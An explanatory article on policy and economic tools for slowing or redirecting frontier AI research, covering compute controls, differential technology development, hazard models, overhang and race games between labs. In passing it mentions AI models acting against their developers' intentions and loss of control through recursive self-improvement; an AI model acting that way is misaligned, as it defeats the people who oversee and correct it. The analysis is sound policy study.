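# Legal and Economic Tools for Slowing or Redirecting Research into Dangerous AI Capabilities

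## What does it mean to slow or redirect research into dangerous AI capabilities?

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) divides roughly into two kinds. Capability research makes AI systems able to do more, through new training methods or larger training runs. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and testing. Some of the abilities that capability research produces could cause mass harm if people misused them or lost control of them. Governments, courts, research funders and AI companies can slow the research that leads to these abilities, or redirect money and talent toward protection against them. Other industries have long been subject to bans, licences, taxes and lawsuits, but a cap on how fast the best AI models may improve is still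 mostly a proposal.

### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Its researchers first test ideas, such as a change in a network's design or a better way to prepare data, in many smaller experiments. The ideas that work go into a large training run, in which thousands of chips pass huge amounts of text, images and code through a neural network. When the network makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, which are called weights. The developer ends the run with a set of trained weights. A further round of training, called post-training, turns this raw network into a usable product. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards and releases it, either as an online service or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Running a finished model, for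 customers or inside the company, is called inference.

All of this takes compute, meaning chips and the time spent using them, which engineers often measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Whole companies spend far more. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a group that tracks AI's inputs, Josh You estimates that the developer Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and supporting infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

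Final training runs account for a small part of research spending, though they get most of the attention. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference. It also found that final runs made up a small share of research compute spending at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The share would be somewhat larger if measured in FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. A rule that counts only the computation in the final run therefore doesn't cover most of a developer's research spending.

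A policy can act on five inputs to AI research: compute, algorithms, data, people and money. Compute is the easiest to control, since chips are physical goods and few firms can make the best ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points to the Dutch company ASML, which has a de facto monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. The United States pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China. Algorithms are much harder to control, because a method can spread through a paper or an engineer who changes jobs. Data falls in between, since a government could restrict a particular collection, such as records of how mutations alter a virus, and leave the rest of the internet alone. Grants, visas and employment contracts influence people, while taxes and investors' fear of lawsuits influence funding.

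The inputs can partly replace one another, so a limit on any one gives developers a reason to rely more on the others. For example, better algorithms make up for scarce chips by reaching the same capability with less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use.

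### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

Biological design is one example of a dangerous capability. General-purpose models can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to the models they released because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials still hinders novices.

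AI's role in cyberattacks is better documented. The same survey describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

The third example, automated AI research, has no direct victim. An AI model that does the work of AI researchers could help produce a stronger model, which could help produce the next one, in a loop called recursive self-improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development in general. This speed is dangerous because every other hazard would arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare for it.

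All three are dual-use, meaning the same finding serves both attack and defence. A program that finds a flaw in a web server can help an attacker, but a defender who runs it first can repair the flaw before anyone exploits it. A model that predicts how proteins bind is useful for designing a drug and might be useful for designing a toxin. Automated research could speed up safety work along with everything else. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) adds that a model's safety, like an electric motor's, depends on what people do with it and is not a fixed property. "Dangerous research" is therefore an awkward category for a statute. Often the useful questions are who gets the result first and what they can do with it before others catch up.

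### Stopping, slowing, redirecting and limiting access

Public debate tends to conflate four aims: stopping research into a capability, slowing it, redirecting it, and limiting access to the result. In the case of AI that finds software flaws, a government could stop the research by forbidding anyone to train models for that purpose. It could slow the research so that a given level of skill arrives, for example, two years later than it otherwise would. Calls in 2026 for the "pacing" of frontier AI have this aim. It could redirect the research by paying the same researchers to build tools that repair flaws automatically. Or it could let the research continue at full speed but give the finished model only to the maintainers of important software.

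Limiting access to dangerous capabilities, slowing research into them, and redirecting that research have different effects in practice. Limiting access may not slow frontier research at all, and it fails permanently once somebody publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. Slowing research delays defensive tools as well as offensive ones, unless the policy distinguishes between them. Redirecting research may leave the dangerous work moving as fast as before if the new funding attracts new researchers while the existing ones continue their work.

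The distinction between stopping and slowing is less clear. Nielsen suggests that some kinds of nuclear technology with large commercial potential never appeared, without any legislature having to ban them, because public opposition made the whole field slow and expensive.

### Differential technology development

Differential technology development means delaying technologies that raise a risk while advancing those that lower it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002) as "differential technological development". He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably build a technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or big factories, and with the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he thought people could affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. In biology, that meant promoting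 vaccines, drugs, sensors and protective gear while delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible. Bostrom called work that advances offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, but made a large exception for countries "we identify as responsible".

Steering research can matter even if someone else will do the work anyway. Funding can change when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances, and these all make a difference. Bostrom discusses the objection that steering is futile in *Superintelligence* (2014), in passages reproduced in *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the Effective Altruism Forum. The book sets out a "technological completion conjecture", under which people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively ceases.

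Bostrom also noticed that scientists who call budget cuts futile almost never say the same of budget increases. Self-interest may explain this, but so may a calculation about national advantage. Suppose a technology brings its inventors a benefit B and imposes a larger total harm H on everyone. If each country expects another to build it regardless, H looks unavoidable, and each may as well take B. Economists use the term "externality" for the part of H that falls on people other than the decision-makers.

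Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) made the idea usable for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They ask which technologies raise a given risk, then look for three kinds that lower it. Sandberg, one of the paper's five co-authors, gives examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does for a power plant or an electronic lock does for a nuclear warhead. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without altering its source. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, though these could equally count as safety technologies. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

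In AI, alignment research is the clearest example of a safety technology. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders is a defence against pathogens designed with AI's help. Substitutes are harder to find, though a narrow model that only predicts protein shapes might do some of the tasks of a general agent that can plan whole experiments.

The effect of a delay depends on the relative timing of a danger and the protection against it. If the danger arrives first, people are exposed until the protection arrives. Delaying the danger by a year shortens that period as much as bringing the protection forward by a year. If both are delayed by a year, the exposure starts a year later but lasts just as long.

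### Can anyone tell in advance which technologies are dangerous?

The main objection to slowing or redirecting research is that it requires someone to judge a technology's effects before the technology exists. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes the classic version of this objection, the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life, people know too little about its harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, control has become difficult.

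People have a poor record of predicting how research will be used. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, officials saw no significant military value in the work and the censors let him publish a book on it; American engineers translated the book and used it in designing the stealth bomber.

Nielsen argues that people can foresee a technology and still disagree about whether it protects anyone. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that has one has less to fear from retaliation and might be more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who has immunised only their own side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are protective overall. Bostrom's 2002 paper, for example, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth accelerating because it might help against dangerous nanotechnology.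 Nielsen suspects that few people would now consider work on superintelligence protective.

Sandbrink and colleagues reply that it is sometimes possible to foresee a technology's risks and to change the timing of its development. Sandberg describes three situations that allow foresight. The risk may follow from a defining feature of the technology, as with experiments meant to make a pathogen spread more easily. Progress may follow a smooth trend that planners can extend. Or the technology may spread slowly enough for people to watch its effects and respond. Cryptographers, for example, are building codes that quantum computers cannot break before any quantum computer can break the present ones. An earlier abstract of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology, when its harms no longer have to be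 predicted. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the claim that foresight is sometimes viable.

For AI, this reply works much better for some targets than for others. Testers can measure how well successive models find software flaws and anticipate the next step. The effects of a new training method are harder to predict because it may improve all of a model's capabilities at once, and Sandberg concedes that the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies. This favours aiming policy at specific capabilities where possible and reviewing it often.

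Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, warn that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a handful of coordinating actors, leads its progress. Epoch AI counted only five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025, but they are rivals.

### The instruments

Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven groups: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications, the platforms that support those applications, and users. The further upstream a rule applies, the less selective it is. A chip shortage affects both cancer research and malware, while a rule about users can target malware alone but has to reach a great many people. The instruments also differ in timing, with licences acting before any harm occurs and incident reports after it. Liability is imposed after harm, but the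 prospect of paying damages can change what a company does beforehand.

| Instrument | What it acts on | Who wields it | Slows or redirects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on a type of research or model | Experiments, training runs, people | Legislatures; states by treaty | Stops the covered work; redirects if researchers can move to a neighbouring field |
| Approval regulation (no training, use or release until a public body permits it) | Training runs, releases | A regulator with statutory powers | Slows; redirects toward testing if approval depends on safety evidence |
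| Speed limit | Growth in compute or capability | Governments, or developers by agreement | Slows |
| Export controls and customer checks | Chips and cloud computing | Governments, through chip makers and cloud companies | Limits access; slows those it shuts out |
| Tax on compute or capability research | Money | Legislatures | Slows; redirects if safety research is exempt |
| Liability for harm | The expected cost of an accident or misuse | Courts and legislatures | Redirects toward precaution; slows if the likely damages are large |
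| Grants, prizes and purchase commitments | Money, people | Governments, charities, companies | Redirects |
| Agreement between rivals | Timing of training and release | Developers, within competition law | Slows |
| Secrecy and limits on publication | Algorithms, data | Governments, journals, developers | Limits access; slows followers more than leaders |
| Restricted release | Finished models and their weights | Developers, sometimes under government pressure | Limits access |
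| Disclosure and incident reporting | Information about risks | Legislatures and regulators | Neither directly; gives others grounds to act |

Two prominent American state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, belong mainly in the last row. Signed in September and December 2025 respectively, they require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties for noncompliance. Neither requirement limits how fast a developer may proceed. Curl and Rozenshtein wrote in March 2026 that the two laws were beginning to work as a de facto national standard for catastrophic risk.

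## When does slower development reduce the danger?

A delay gives people more time to prepare for the next AI model, but it also exposes them to the dangers of the current one for longer. It makes the world safer only if the first effect is larger. The two effects are easiest to compare for a single decision-maker, such as a government that controls all frontier development and has no rivals.

### State hazard and step hazard

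Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes two sources of danger, and Gan (2026) applies the distinction to frontier models in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. State hazard is the danger per month of having a given model in the world. The longer people use a model, the more chances there are for it to act against its developers' intentions or for criminals to misuse it. Step hazard is the danger per unit of capability gained. It comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes.

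Hazards add up along the way. If their total is H, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H)

When the total H is small, the risk P is almost equal to it. For example, an H of 0.05 gives a risk of 4.9%. As H grows, P falls further below it, because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving from one generation of models to a much stronger one takes a year at full speed. The state hazard is 0.01 a month, or 0.12 over the year, and the step itself has a hazard of 0.50. At half speed, the developer takes the same step, but the world spends two years with the intermediate models instead of one.

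| Path | State hazard | Step hazard | Total (H) | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 46% |
| Half speed, nothing learned | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 52% |
| Half speed, extra time halves both hazards | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 31% |

The extra year adds risk by itself, so slowing down helps only if people use the time to reduce the hazards. In this example, safety research would need to cut both hazards by only about a sixth to make half speed as safe as full speed. If all of the 0.62 were state hazard, half speed with no safety progress would raise the risk from 46% to 71%, and researchers would have to halve the hazard to bring the risk back to 46%.

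The example also assumes that haste doesn't make the step more dangerous. But a developer in a hurry may skip tests, and slowing down would then lower the step hazard even if nobody learned anything new.

### An argument for going faster

The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that concern for long-term survival should usually favour faster technological development. In their basic model, the danger in any year depends only on how advanced technology is at the time. Humanity has to pass through every level to reach the next, so moving faster means spending less time at the dangerous ones. Stopping is the worst choice because the danger then never falls. Even a hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% risk over a thousand years, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

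Rising wealth strengthens the argument for faster growth. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they're willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as an economy grows, as some kinds of pollution have, and faster growth would bring the safer period forward. The gain can be modest. In one illustrative simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology adds about 0.7 percentage points to a 65% chance of survival.

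The result depends on the assumption that everything relevant to safety speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which safety measures improve simply with the passage of time, while people choose how fast dangerous technology improves. In that case, speeding up the technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

Slower development seems to help with safety measures that take months or years however good the models are, such as writing laws and replacing insecure software, because more of this work can be finished before stronger models arrive. But it also postpones some alignment research. Some experiments are possible only on models that already show the behaviour researchers are worried about, and stronger models may do some of the research themselves.

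Step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk, complicates their case further. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, speed doesn't change the total. If annual risk rises more than in proportion to speed, for example because running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in sequence, then faster development is more dangerous, at least before any policy response. If it rises less than in proportion, faster development is safer.

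In a later version under the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) put the claim in terms of the safest growth rate, which they find is typically above zero and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage from the paper which adds that transition risk can put an upper limit on that rate. 2PM then concludes that only speed reduces exposure to danger, a much stronger claim. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state explicitly that they aren't arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. They also grant that differential technology development may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. A limit on frontier AI alone would be a selective measure of this sort, and the paper's general case for growth doesn't settle whether it would help.

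### Waiting in order to learn

People may also go slowly to find out whether a technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. At first, nobody knows whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to the technology's power.

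Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best plan is to let the least dangerous sectors adopt the new technology first and the others follow as confidence grows. In a numerical example, the planner initially believes there is a 20% chance that the technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If it did, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

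A better technology should spread more slowly, in part because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, which makes getting stuck with it worse. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, where a short delay now hardly affects it. In the early years, however, a higher growth rate can justify faster adoption, because the new technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner.

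Without regulation, firms adopt a dangerous technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector, at the expected damage that firms there don't bear. A uniform tax delays adoption everywhere, but firms with little to lose still adopt first, and their sectors may be the most dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster is low enough, either instead of a uniform tax or on top of one.

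In this model, the argument for waiting depends on the assumption that people learn as time passes, at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn from real-world use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without putting AI on the market. If regulators learn from use, holding AI back delays both its benefits and the evidence about its harms.

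Gans's argument is convincing for harms that start small and that people can correct. A school that finds its pupils learn less with an AI tutor can stop using it. The argument is much weaker for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because the first clear evidence of harm may be the pandemic itself.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse the decision. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it suffers less than society does from a bad outcome, or gains more from a good one. In this model, the best rule is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator revises at each date as evidence comes in.

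"Best" here means the rule gives the strongest guarantee in the worst case, whatever the firm may know privately. The regulator works out the development path it would choose on its own information and makes that path the ceiling. The firm can go slower than this but not faster. If it chooses to go slower, it presumably has a reason, such as a chance that bad news will arrive before it has committed itself. Since society has even more to lose from bad news, the firm's caution serves society too.

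The speed limit is also practical, because it is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator who can't bind itself in advance would still want to keep at every later date. The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), in which people learn only by doing, derived a different rule, a fixed tax on research and development up to a hard quota.

The 2026 result requires a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce a cap on it. It also requires the firm and society to agree about which outcomes are good and bad, even if they weigh them differently. The model doesn't cover a developer that would profit from a catastrophe or that refuses to believe in the danger.

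### How much risk is growth worth?

A planner who learns how large a risk is must still decide how much of it to accept. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, considers a society that can use AI to grow faster, but with some chance of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman note that the amount of risk it should accept depends crucially on its risk aversion and on whether there is a limit to the wellbeing that consumption can bring.

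Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth as much as six years' consumption, and that every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. A planner would then accept an extinction risk of up to 28% for a tenfold rise in income, and up to 43% for a hundredfold rise. If each doubling instead adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, the planner would accept at most 13% for the tenfold rise, and never more than about 14% however rich people became, because the total wellbeing that extra income can add is limited.

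*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where growth itself raises the risk of extinction. If risk aversion is above one, which means wellbeing has an upper limit, the model's planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. The planner tolerates much more if risk aversion is one or lower.

According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Jones's model implicitly treats each advance as carrying a fixed risk. The planner may therefore want to stop at some level of technology, but the pace of development up to that point doesn't change the total risk.

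### Overhang

Overhang is the unused potential that builds up in chips and methods while a restriction is in force. Suppose a government forbids training runs above a certain size for six months. Factories keep making chips, and algorithms keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train a stronger model than the one they had to postpone.

felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, calls this a snapback. Capabilities don't fully return to their old path, but for a while they rise faster than they would have without the pause. The loss of time can be large. In Gan's numerical scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of development delays the end by only 5.2 months.

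A short, early pause may also add time at the wrong stage of development. The same essay describes "critical windows", ranges of capability that aren't yet seriously dangerous but are close enough for preparation to be unusually productive. Alignment researchers, for example, can experiment on models that resemble the ones they're worried about. A pause that ends before the window opens only delays the window. If the snapback is still under way when the window opens, researchers get less time inside it than they would have had without a pause.

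One reply is to slow down less sharply and for longer. A cap on training compute that starts before the window and rises gradually through it lengthens this valuable period and releases some of the overhang along the way. The overhang still grows, however, so more actors can afford to exceed the cap and each has more to gain from doing so, which makes the cap harder to enforce. A longer window also gives thieves more time to steal a model's weights.

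Catching up quickly after a pause isn't always bad. Early models carry little state hazard, so waiting with them adds little risk, and a developer that returns with more compute spends less time with the later, more dangerous ones. In Gan's scenario, the early pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This result holds only if step hazard doesn't grow with speed, and it might if developers rush to train models after a ban.

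Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, lists overhang as one way restraint could do harm, but he thinks even limited or temporary restraint could make a significant difference. He particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", meaning developing the ability to slow down if the evidence gets worse. An early pause could help build that ability even if it adds little research time, provided governments use it to set up the monitoring and legal powers they would need later.

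### The cost of delayed benefits

Slower development also delays any benefits from AI. If AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's faster case, a one-year delay would leave income about 1.8% lower in every later year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a year of life is again worth six years' consumption, cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points would make up for this loss.

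If AI-designed treatments would prevent a million deaths a year, a one-year delay would result in a million more deaths. In a world of eight billion people, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about an eightieth of a percentage point to save as many lives in expectation. This threshold rises in proportion to the number of deaths AI could prevent, so people who expect it to end most disease should require a much larger reduction in risk. Both thresholds are low compared with the changes in the worked example, but a delay in which nobody learns anything raises the risk, so it meets neither.

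*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that postponing superintelligence leaves humanity exposed for longer to natural disasters, human-made threats and other risky technologies, some of which a safe superintelligence might prevent. A government that slows frontier AI could offset part of this added risk by continuing to fund vaccines and pandemic detection, and by letting hospitals and laboratories keep using existing models.

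## How does competition between developers change what a restriction does?

Several companies develop frontier AI, and each sets its pace while watching the others, whereas the last section assumed a single decision-maker. A company that slows down bears the full commercial cost, but everyone shares the gain in safety, which may be small if a rival does not slow down too. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on which companies it binds and how the rest respond.

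### A race between two labs

Suppose two AI companies, or labs, compete for a prize worth 100, such as market leadership. Each can be careful or go fast, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

If both labs are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 2%, so each can expect 50 − 2 = 48. If only one goes fast, its chance of winning rises to 80% and the risk of catastrophe rises to 10%. The fast lab can then expect 80 − 10 = 70 and the careful one 20 − 10 = 10. If both go fast, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 20%, so each can expect 50 − 20 = 30.

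| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A is careful | A 48, B 48 (risk 2%) | A 10, B 70 (risk 10%) |
| Lab A goes fast | A 70, B 10 (risk 10%) | A 30, B 30 (risk 20%) |

Lab A does better by going fast whatever Lab B does. It gets 70 instead of 48 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 10 if B is fast. The same holds for B, so both go fast and get 30, although each would get 48 if both were careful. Both going fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing only its own choice.

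The labs race even though they fear the catastrophe. A lab that speeds up to match a fast rival gains 30 in expected prize money and loses 10 through the added risk. Its rival loses 40, the same 30 in prize money plus 10 from the added risk, but the first lab doesn't consider that loss when it decides. It doesn't consider harm to the public either, because the game leaves that out.

A penalty on going fast can make both labs careful. A lab gains 22 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 20 if its rival is also fast, so any penalty above 22 is enough. Neither lab then incurs the penalty, and each has an expected payoff of 48 instead of 30. A lab may therefore sincerely ask for a rule that it wouldn't follow if its rival didn't.

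Now suppose a penalty of 30 applies to Lab A only. Going fast against a fast rival would give A an expected payoff of zero, so it chooses to be careful and gets 10. Lab B still goes fast. The risk of catastrophe halves, from 20% to 10%, but B now wins four times out of five and its expected payoff rises from 30 to 70. This may be a good outcome if it doesn't matter who wins, but it is a worse one if B is the more reckless lab. One-sided limits can even raise global risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries and finds that this happens when a risk ceiling applies only to the leader, because the follower keeps racing.

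### Rivals, hostility and information

An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

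When no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally safe rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens 1/n of the time with n equally safe teams. The two effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

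Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
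| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

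In this model, knowledge of rivals' capabilities raises the risk because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But a leader that sees it is far ahead has less reason to hurry. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that revealing capabilities has both effects, so it can raise or lower the risk. The paper also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning.

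### More labs, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Spreading the same total resources over more firms raises both the share spent on speed and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

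Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to model a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. The common rule in the table is the research share that would maximise the labs' joint payoff, so the case for it does not depend on concern for the public.

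| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the prize a lab might lose to a rival. Another 0.005 comes from each lab counting only a third of the hazard its own speed adds.

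These figures show the direction of the effects better than their size. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to race at that speed. Gan therefore assumed the fast race and calculated the effects of changing it. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%.

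One of those results suggests a policy that doesn't limit research. Halving the effect of a head start on the odds of winning lowers the risk in the three-lab race from 75% to 49%. Rules that make it easy for customers to switch between AI providers might have some of this effect.

The two models differ on what happens when one lab slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize relative to what every surviving lab keeps. In the main case, when one lab cuts its research almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The risk falls to 57%, but this reduction is only about a quarter of what the common rule achieves.

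### When can rivals restrain themselves?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and in a second paper two months later, and ask when such restraint could last without a regulator.

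The two-lab game can't answer this, because each lab moves once and never sees what the other does. In the second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Call the danger of an endless race λ. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

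- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not.
- If λ lies between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster progress in safety makes restraint more attractive, because a firm that advances only as fast as safety does then gives up less growth.

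The middle range matters most for policy. Both firms earn more there if both hold back, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one numerical example, a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had also raced. The regulator may then only have to convince each firm that the other will comply with a restriction, since the threat of a renewed race helps deter both from breaking it. Below the lower cutoff, the regulator has to counter an incentive to race that is always present. λ measures the danger to the firms' own profits, so a risk that the public finds intolerable could still fall in the lowest range.

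Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals can see a model only after its release, a firm can race in private and gain a lead. When safety advances at half the firms' top speed, six months of secret racing produce a lead worth three months of full-speed work. For risks in the middle range that stay below the upper cutoff, restraint can survive only if the delay before rivals see a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening this delay by placing outside evaluators inside companies.

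In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about rivals is dangerous because teams choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can cut corners but can't offer to slow down together. When firms can watch and respond to each other, information also lets them reward restraint. But in *Racing to Ruin*, where a decision to stop is permanent, quicker detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. And if neither firm is confident enough that its rival is rational, both race until disaster.

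### Effort moves to whatever is left free

Restrictions rarely cover everything a lab could do to get ahead. Suppose the law in the two-lab game penalises only large training runs, and a lab can get the same speed from better algorithms at an extra cost of 15. Against a careful rival, a lab that uses this workaround gets 55, compared with 48 if it is careful. Against a fast rival, it gets 15, compared with 10. Both labs therefore use the workaround, the risk stays at 20%, and each lab is 15 worse off than without the law. Raising the legal penalty to 1,000 would make no difference, because the penalty doesn't apply to the workaround. The rule works only if the workaround also costs more than 22.

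Gan finds a similar response to a rule that requires more safety work. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The risk still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would be 4% with the same safety share and a common rule on research. Labs in this model earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model probably exaggerates how readily a real company would abandon its customers.

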